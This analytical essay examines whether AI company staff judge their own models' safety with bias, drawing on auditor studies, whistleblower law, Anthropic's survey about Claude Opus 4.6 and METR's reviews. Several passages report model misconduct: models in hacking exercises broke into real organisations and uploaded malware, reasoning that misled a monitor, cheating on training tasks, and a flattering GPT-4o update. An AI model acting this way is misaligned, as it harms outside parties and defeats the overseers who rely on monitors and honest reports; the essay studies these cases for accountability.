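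Her endorsement is weak evidence that a model is safe, because she so often endorses unsafe ones. An objection from her is much more informative, because she is eight times as likely to object to an unsafe model as to a safe one. This is why people take statements against interest seriously. But the effect depends on how rarely she objects to safe models. If she objected to 20 per cent of them, an objection would raise the chance that a model is unsafe to only 18 per cent.

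The example also shows that dissent doesn't refute the expected bias, because this employee is heavily biased yet objects to two in every five unsafe models. Similarly, in Moore and colleagues' first experiment, even auditors working for the company rejected its accounting 71 per cent of the time. Dissent does disprove the crude claim that nobody who owns shares in an AI company can think badly of its models. But testing for bias requires comparing how often staff object with how often equally informed outsiders would object to the same models, and even a long list of dissenters doesn't provide that comparison.

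An alarming estimate doesn't show that someone is free of bias either. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10 per cent, but he still leans towards optimism if an outsider with his knowledge and no stake would put it at 30 per cent, and towards pessimism if the outsider would say 2 per cent.

Additional objections are weaker evidence when they share a source. If two employees in the example reached their objections independently, the chance that the model is unsafe would rise to about 88 per cent, and with three it would be about 98 per cent. But if all three objected because of the same alarming test, a reader who had heard one objection would learn almost nothing from the other two, and a fault in the test would make all three wrong. Colleagues in a safety team usually share test results and read one another's arguments. Some will also find it easier to object once a respected colleague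 has done so.

The same caution applies to endorsements, probably with more force. Ten independent endorsements would lower the chance to about 0.1 per cent, but endorsements from ten employees of one company are not independent, because the employees share an employer and usually a financial interest, as well as their evidence.

The number of people who could have objected also matters. For example, about 5% of employees might mistakenly object to a safe model, and about 40% might object to an unsafe one. Five objections would then be reassuring if 100 employees had all given an opinion, but much more worrying if only ten had seen the results. Reports of dissent seldom give the number of people who could have objected.

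### Who leaves, who keeps quiet and who talks to reporters

Worried people are more likely to leave, which makes the staff as a whole look less worried. Suppose 20 people on a team of 100 think the next model is too dangerous, and ten of them resign over a year. The company replaces them with people who already know its reputation, only one of whom shares the worry. A survey would now find 11 worried people instead of 20, even though nobody had changed their mind and the model was no safer.

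Something like this has probably happened at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo thought the company was close to building AI as capable as people but was not ready to handle it, and that he suspected colleagues in safety research had left because they thought the same. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks.

Departures make a company's remaining staff look more confident, but former staff also give most of the public warnings because they can speak more freely. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, former insiders, including Coxon, warned of losing control of AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the council how big the risk was. A listener would probably overestimate how worried current staff are if they heard only the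 former staff, and would learn very little about what either group believes if they relied on the companies.

People who leave in protest also have their own motives for thinking badly of the company. Coxon gave up shares, and it would be painful for him to conclude that he did so for nothing.

Mills's two dozen sources are not a representative sample of the staff either. If 5 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees objected to a safe model, that would be 265 people, about ten times as many as she spoke to in and around both companies. Some of her sources work outside the companies, and a journalist looking for concern will find concerned people. But employees who speak to a reporter about unreleased models risk their jobs, so each source could represent many colleagues who kept quiet. The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but it gives little indication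 of how common they are.

A private survey of everyone who had seen the test results would be better evidence, provided the company didn't follow up only with the people whose answers it disliked.

### Warnings as advertising

Some people think the warnings are a sales pitch. They reason that a product that could end the world must be extremely powerful, so investors should want a share of it. Republicans in Congress have dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), and President Donald Trump has largely dismissed them as fearmongering, according to Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026). If the warnings are a sales pitch, they aren't statements against interest.

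Coxon anticipated this objection. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote when he announced his resignation, and he later told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because none of his equity had vested. This is a good answer for Anthropic but a less complete one for the industry as a whole, because he still holds equity in OpenAI and would profit if frightening talk raised the value of every AI company. But he accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote its shares.

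The suspicion is more plausible when executives issue the warning. Amodei called for slower AI development about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors could easily have taken his concern as a sign of how good the technology was.

But critics can find a motive for whatever an employee says about a model's safety. They can say that she calls it safe because she wants to sell it, or that she calls it dangerous because she wants to advertise its power or because a safety researcher's career depends on there being something to fear. An explanation that fits either verdict gives no reason to believe one over the other.

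Anyone who attributes every reassuring verdict by AI staff to their shares in the company, and every alarming one to rare courage, is applying the research on auditors too freely. No verdict could then count against the theory. Moore and colleagues did test their theory, since their two groups of auditors could have given the same answers.

The advertising theory can also be partly tested. If it were true, staff would dwell on how capable the models are and avoid saying anything that might put off customers or bring in regulators. *Pacing the Frontier* fits the theory fairly well, because its signatories described very powerful technology and asked for no immediate restriction. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence fits it badly, as do some employees' complaints to Mills that executives were out of touch with the risks.

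### How a company can lean further than its staff

Even if outsiders knew what every employee believed, they wouldn't know what the company would decide. The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* begins with a company that must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. Every employee might prefer to lose the market share. But a company that cared only about money would take the risk, because it would lose no more if the world ended than if it went bankrupt.

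The essay then describes ways the company could end up gambling even if its employees are decent people, including selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent and applicants' honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent. If the company hires only people who put the risk below 10 per cent, its staff will on average put it at 5 per cent. The staff as a group would then be too optimistic, even though their jobs hadn't changed anyone's mind and each of them would pass a test for the kind of shift Moore and colleagues measured.

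Employees may also comply because they are unable to coordinate. Imagine ten engineers who all oppose a release, at a company that will replace anyone who refuses to work on it. They might stop the release if they all refused, but each knows that if she alone refuses, she will lose her job and the model will come out a few weeks later. So all ten comply, and an outsider assumes they all support the release. The essay points out that a lone refusal still has some effect, because the company loses time and has to make do with someone less skilled.

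A company can also divide information among its teams. If recognising a danger requires knowing three facts, and three teams know one each but rarely talk, nobody will see the danger. This can happen without anyone planning it, because big companies separate their teams anyway and managers tend to promote people whose work obviously helps the business.

The essay presents these as possibilities, and leaves open whether the overall effect inside real AI companies might even be towards responsible behaviour. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, gave his impressions in the comments. He thought selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave under the stress. He doubted that separating information mattered much. He also said that safety work got far more support if it improved the company's models or prevented an embarrassing failure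 in a current product. A team studying a danger several years away would then struggle for resources even if nobody disagreed with it.

Gao guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI did not take the risk of extinction seriously. Korbak and colleagues count 394 people at OpenAI who have since signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Concern may have grown, although signing an officially endorsed statement is an easy way to show it. Before the dismissals of October 2026, Gao also wrote that OpenAI didn't really fire people for caring about extinction. In his experience, most worried people left because they felt sidelined.

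Internal dissent is most useful for correcting a verdict when it reaches the people who decide. If 70 of 100 staff would delay a model but the release committee is made up of five of the other 30, the official verdict will be "safe". A critic might then conclude that AI staff are biased, even though most of them judged correctly and were overruled.

### Exxon's climate scientists

At the oil company Exxon, such a gap lasted for decades. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared what happened with the forecasts that the company's scientists had made or reported in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate. The average forecast was for about 0.2°C of warming per decade, much the same as forecasts by independent academics and governments. The scientists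 also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age.

The company publicly cast doubt on this kind of work. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or sheer speculation. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone, and has argued that critics mistake its internal debates for a campaign of disinformation.

The Exxon case is evidence against the view that pay distorts every professional's judgment. The company stood to lose a great deal if its scientists were right about warming, but as a group they showed no sign of leaning towards the answer that suited their employer. Their evidence left them less latitude than AI safety staff have, because they used physical models that other climate scientists shared and published some of their results in journals where rivals could check them. They also passed on some forecasts from outside researchers,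 which would have kept them close to the consensus.

The Exxon case therefore supports the essay's claim that a company's public position can be much more slanted than its experts' beliefs. The remedy for that gap is to publish what the experts wrote, but this would help much less if the experts themselves were biased.

Unlike Exxon's leaders, the leaders of AI companies publicly warn about their own product. If staff at Anthropic or OpenAI disagreed with their company, it would more likely be about a narrower question, such as whether a particular model is ready for release. That disagreement would be harder for outsiders to see, because a company can talk frankly about the dangers of AI in general while overruling its testers on the model it is about to sell.

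### Protection for auditors and AI staff who object

US law gives a dissenting auditor more protection than a dissenting AI safety researcher, mainly because misstating a company's accounts is illegal and building a dangerous model usually isn't. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, which can include its auditors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC can also pay whistleblowers in large cases 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, although auditors qualify only in limited circumstances.

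Anthropic's staff gained the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley when its shares began trading in November. If executives told investors that a model was safe while knowing it wasn't, an employee who reported them might be covered. But she would have to reasonably suspect fraud or a breach of securities rules, so the law would probably not help her if she thought her managers had sincerely misjudged the risk.

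California's SB 53, which deals with AI directly, protects safety warnings only when the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They give the example of an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and told the government. It is unclear whether any current law would protect her. The federal law that covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government employees, and most state laws protect only people who report that someone has broken the law.

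Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI company staff, so they could report a grave danger without first identifying a crime. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced a broader bill in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction.

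Even under better laws, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. A court would have the same difficulty with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, because the company says they mishandled information and they say they were doing their jobs.

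Whistleblower laws mainly help people who expose wrongdoing, but a biased verdict is usually an honest mistake. US auditing standards also cover honest disagreements, requiring auditors to record any disagreement within the team about a significant matter, and how they resolved it, in files that inspectors can later read. AI companies have no such duty, so someone reading a system card usually can't tell whether a "low" risk verdict was unanimous or whether four of the ten testers objected.

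## What AI company staff's own safety assessments show

Outsiders can rarely follow a safety judgment by AI company staff as closely as they can with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. Anthropic's case that the model couldn't yet replace its researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The system card gives their answers, including those of five people who at first disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR later read the survey questions and some private evidence.

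These documents show how some AI company staff judged the safety of their own models, while research on auditors and doctors only suggests how such staff are likely to judge. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, so the company may look worse than others that disclose less.

### What would count as evidence of bias

Biased people make mistakes that tend to go in one direction. A wrong verdict alone doesn't show bias, because people with no stake make mistakes too. To check for bias, we can compare the staff's verdicts with those of outsiders who saw the same material, or with what happened later.

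Suppose a company's staff and an outside panel read the same evidence on 20 models and disagree about six of them. If neither group is biased, the staff should rate the model safer than the panel does in about half of those six cases. They would do so in all six only 1 time in 64, so that result would be good evidence of bias. They would do so in four or more about a third of the time by chance. Even six out of six wouldn't show which group was biased, since the panel might be too easily alarmed.

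Later events can show whether staff judged a model's safety correctly, but this evidence is skewed in the critics' favour. Releasing a dangerous model may lead to a widely reported incident, but a company that holds back a safe one may never learn that the delay was unnecessary. Most known mistakes will therefore be over-optimistic, even if staff are too cautious just as often.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

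Anthropic's policy at the time imposed extra safety requirements once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic feared that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. Staff had planned to use automated tests to rule out this ability, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't do the researcher's job.

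Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, it had to make code run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and organise long tasks. That was more than double its result with the standard set-up, so better scaffolding might have revealed other abilities too.

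Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher in their area after three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, which gave it some reason to follow up. For example, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different standard, or thought less of the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

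The choice of whom to ask also affected the result. Earlier surveys focused on the staff who used the models most, but this one deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic argued that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people need experience with a model to judge it well. Both points are reasonable, but the change probably made "unlikely" a more common answer. The new group gave lower estimates of how much the model raised their productivity than respondents in the earlier surveys did.

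Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would change its verdict. It said only that it would expect many, across most or all parts of the company, if a model met the threshold. Five positive answers out of 16 might not have changed the verdict even if nobody had contacted those five people.

The system card describes the argument for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and predicts that models in the near future could well cross it. Anthropic also published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, to the standard it would have had to meet if the model had crossed the threshold. The other requirement was a level of security that Anthropic already had in place. Finding that the model had crossed the threshold would therefore have required little extra safety work, which makes a strong financial motive for this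 particular verdict less likely.

### What METR found in the survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used the survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR began reviewing that argument on 6 March and finished on 27 April, nearly three months after the model's release. It wrote two versions of its review. The original covered the report as it stood, and the updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

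METR's most basic objection was that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported that none believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

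The survey's wording also suggested that "no" was the expected answer. At the top of the form, staff read that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next level of precautions in or out. Above the crucial question, they read that Anthropic wanted to understand which abilities of an entry-level researcher "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it might be appropriate to state the survey's purpose, but that the framing could nudge staff to understate what the model could do.

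METR also criticised Anthropic for questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk. Those people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer when talking to a colleague than when filling in a form. METR classed this as a minor issue. It saw only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five strongly.

Checking only the answers on one side can distort a survey's result. In an invented survey of 100 staff, 20 believe that a model could replace a researcher and 80 don't, but one in ten people in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is therefore 26 positive answers, 18 intended and 8 mistaken. If the company contacts only those 26 people, the 8 correct themselves and the count falls to 18. Contacting everyone would have given the right figure, 20. The one-sided check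 makes the count too low, but still closer to the truth than 26. The greater risk is that people who meant their answer will back down. If a third of those 18 did so, the count would fall to 12.

One of the five Anthropic staff never gave a revised answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a "no". In its original review, METR called this a significant problem. It said a more accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-ups, fifteen people thought the chance was below 50 per cent and one had not directly answered. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

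The survey question covered only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report left out that word, so staff had ruled out less than readers would think. This mistake, the miscounted answer, the follow-ups and the wording all pushed the result towards less risk. One would expect this pattern from biased staff, even if each choice seemed harmless to the person who made it.

METR's task would also tend to produce this pattern. METR was checking whether the evidence supported a reassuring conclusion, so it had more reason to look for flaws that made the conclusion seem too strong. Anthropic also made at least one choice that weakened its own case. It sent METR private information that it left out of the report, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made. METR considered this information meaningful additional evidence that the risk was low, so someone determined to make the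 model look safe would have wanted to include it.

METR's objection to Anthropic's reasoning is harder to address than its objections to the survey. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that a model could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this alone could greatly speed up AI progress. Even if all sixteen survey answers about replacing a researcher were unbiased, they wouldn't rule that out.

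### A right answer from inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original risk report alone. But by then METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of science.

The agreement shows that the verdict was probably right, but it provides little evidence about the process behind it. An employee who answered "no" about every model, without looking at any evidence, would also have been right about Opus 4.6. She would be wrong only if a model could do the job, which is when the answer would matter most. We would need a case in which the right answer was "yes" to find out whether Anthropic's process would have detected such a model.

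On the other hand, this is a rare case in which outsiders saw much of the same material as the staff, and their verdict was no more alarming. They disagreed with the staff about how much proof the verdict needed. That could still be a sign of bias, since people tend to ask for less evidence when they like a conclusion. But the staff had to decide in February, before METR's evidence from months of public use existed. Anthropic could have written then that it thought the risk was very low but couldn't yet show it.

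Other outsiders reacted similarly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote "Yikes" about Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, but he agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safeguards and thought other companies' procedures were worse. METR reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage and found, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

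Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of the automated research section, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. That counts in its favour, given how critical the review is. Reviewers may still write differently when they know a company can block their work. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

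### Misbehaviour that pre-release checks missed

Opus 4.6 was also involved in a failure that the staff didn't know about when they assessed the model. Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it hacking exercises in which it must find a secret piece of text on a target computer. An outside partner built some of these exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

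On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Its staff found the break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of exercises, but only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free email provider instead. It then uploaded malicious software, which 15 computer systems installed. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

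In a fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Staff had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In June, Anthropic had rated the risk from Mythos 5 acting against its developers' intentions as "very low". (The summary of the system card at first read "low", but Anthropic treated that as a slip and corrected it to match the rest of the document.)

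The search had also missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. From them it learned of a fourth incident, in January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for the finished model said that none of the issues staff had identified rose to concerning levels. Staff were presumably describing honestly what they knew, but the company already had the records of the attack. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

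This seems to be a failure to look more than a failure to weigh evidence fairly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, and only afterwards. But motivated reasoning also affects where people look. Staff who expect a model to behave well have less reason to search 141,000 records, and Anthropic's staff did so only after a competitor had found trouble. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's argument for low risk relies partly on its ability to notice when a model misbehaves, which it failed to do in these exercises.

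The same document describes a clearer error of judgment. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training tasks, such as tasks that reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for too long. People who question alarming results more than reassuring ones would be expected to make this kind of error. Anthropic doesn't say how many warnings the reviewers dismissed correctly, or how many harmless tasks they removed, so the size of any bias is unknown.

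Staff sometimes undid or delayed work to deal with such problems. In February they undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was cheating. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks, and put those back only after repairing them.

### Three explanations of the same incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistakenly treated everything they could reach as part of the simulation. On this account, the main fault was in how the exercise was set up.

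By 31 August, Anthropic blamed two faults in the models as well as poor security. The models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the misleading instructions had contributed.

For the fuller assessment that followed, researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

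Anthropic put more of the blame on its models with each new explanation. If the staff had simply been uncertain in July, their first guess might as easily have been too harsh on the models. Anthropic's excuse is that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which explains why the first account was wrong but not why the error favoured the company.

The direction of the mistake may also have an innocent explanation. Someone who reads a record in a hurry will probably take the model's stated reasons at face value, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught the incident, and found that the reasoning would have misled the monitor too. The monitor has no financial stake in Anthropic and would have made much the same mistake as the staff, so we don't need a financial motive to explain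 it.

Anthropic also corrected itself, and published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. But outside pressure helped. The staff found the overlooked records because they were preparing material for METR. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered his question about whether the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents over eight weeks, and may interview staff about confidential matters. Its findings will be a better test than the company's own revisions, since METR will have access to the same records as the staff.

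### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, two weeks after disclosing the incidents. It raised its rating of the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

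In April, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted to errors in its work that would be unacceptable with more capable models. Anthropic said it raised the rating in August because it had become more uncertain after the disclosures of hacking incidents.

This was an unwelcome conclusion for a company about to sell shares to the public, so it is some evidence against bias. The evidence isn't strong, because the incidents were already public and a rating of "very low" would have been hard to defend. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating out of caution. He thought "very low" would have been misleading at best, and was inclined to say "medium" himself. Since Anthropic doesn't strictly define these terms, he and the company might disagree more about which word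 to use than about how large the risk is.

Anthropic had listed eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely. Mowshowitz also objected that the company had prepared for those eight, so its success with them was weak evidence about a danger it hadn't thought of. He finished the argument slightly more worried than he had begun, because he had expected a stronger case. Revealing a bias would take a verdict from someone equally informed with no stake, but Mowshowitz read only the public version and has long been concerned about AI.

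The same report contains a better example of an error that understated the risk. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters didn't run on conversations with the company's contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

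Anthropic raised its risk rating for a period that was already over, so the change corrected a February verdict that had been too favourable and did not reflect a later rise in risk. The staff had believed that a safeguard was working everywhere when it wasn't. They would probably have learned sooner if the filters had been blocking harmless questions, because the contractors asking them would have complained. A filter that silently fails to run prompts no complaints. Even staff with no preferred answer would therefore discover more cases of filters blocking too much than of filters failing to run.

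Anthropic disclosed this failure voluntarily, along with others, such as AI agents having unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was impressed by how much the company volunteered. This openness is good evidence that the staff report what they find, but weaker evidence that they look hard enough or weigh their findings fairly, because a sincere but biased person can be just as open.

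Anthropic relied less on a survey than it had before to judge whether AI could replace its researchers. It had built a test from problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those Mythos Preview could handle reliably. The internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release found the cause of 62.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. A test score leaves less room for interpretation than colleagues' impressions, but Anthropic chose both the problems and the 85 per cent threshold.

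"No" had also become an easier answer, because the question concerned an entry-level researcher in February and Anthropic's whole research staff by August. Mowshowitz reports that substantial numbers of engineers now thought models might be able to replace junior employees within several months, which is close to what five of the 16 had first said about Opus 4.6. He found the new wording acceptable. But he expects Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't.

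METR has checked some of Anthropic's safety assessments. One of its staff tried to bypass the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal use of its models and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Anthropic also reports that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with its rating of "low" for automated research. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning, and in August it thought the effect was still smaller than that. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the difference could easily be due to newer models, since the estimates were made about two months apart.

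### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders know less about how staff at other companies reach their verdicts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve what METR published. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but said it hadn't designed the study, a pilot, to hold companies firmly to account.

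In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and later wrote that releasing it had been the wrong call.

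The staff there had favourable numbers and some colleagues' unfavourable impressions, and the company relied on the numbers. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tests had become unfavourable, and it relied on staff impressions, which were mostly favourable. Both choices allowed the release. Each was reasonable on its own, and two cases are too few to prove anything, but a company that gave more weight to whichever kind of evidence supported release would make the same choices. A company could guard against this by deciding which kind of evidence will count for more before anyone sees the results.

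Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reached unwelcome conclusions about their own models. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The next month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both companies still released the models, so these cases show that staff will accept burdensome precautions, but not that staff would recommend abandoning a product.

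### Insiders' and outsiders' estimates of extinction

Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, which seems to contradict the idea that AI company staff underestimate danger. Outsiders have mostly given lower figures.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
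| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Forecasters with excellent records, in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the survey of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament. Hubinger's figure is at least twice the researchers' median, even though it covers a period a tenth as long. But he is one person, and he leads a safety team. The survey and the tournament are several years old, and their participants hadn't seen the models or incidents of 2026. They might now give much higher figures, or they might have concluded that people can manage such incidents.

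The estimates also concern AI in general, so they can't show whether staff are too generous about their own company's next model.

Even a large new survey of company staff would be hard to interpret, because people choose where to work based partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Staff may therefore be more or less worried than outsiders before the job has had any effect on them.

Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 400 put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, 400 at 10 per cent and 200 at 40 per cent, for an average of 12.4 per cent. A company that attracts worried people hires 4 from the first group, 40 from the second and 40 from the third, so its new staff put the chance at about 24 per cent on average. If working there then halved everyone's estimate, the average would fall to about 12 per cent. A survey comparing staff with the field as a whole would show almost no difference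 in worry, even though working at the company had halved the staff's estimates.

A company that discouraged worried people from joining would create the opposite problem, as in the earlier example of selective hiring. The forecasters in the tournament weren't a neutral standard either. They had earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and their accuracy on those questions may not carry over to something that has never happened.

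Following the same people over time would separate the effect of the job from the effect of hiring. A company could ask everyone who receives a job offer to estimate a few risks before deciding whether to accept, and again a year later. Events during the year would affect both those who joined and those who turned the job down. If estimates fell further among those who joined, the job would be a more likely cause, though they would also have learned things that the others hadn't. The company could reduce that difference in knowledge by giving both groups the same evidence about one model and asking them how dangerous it is.
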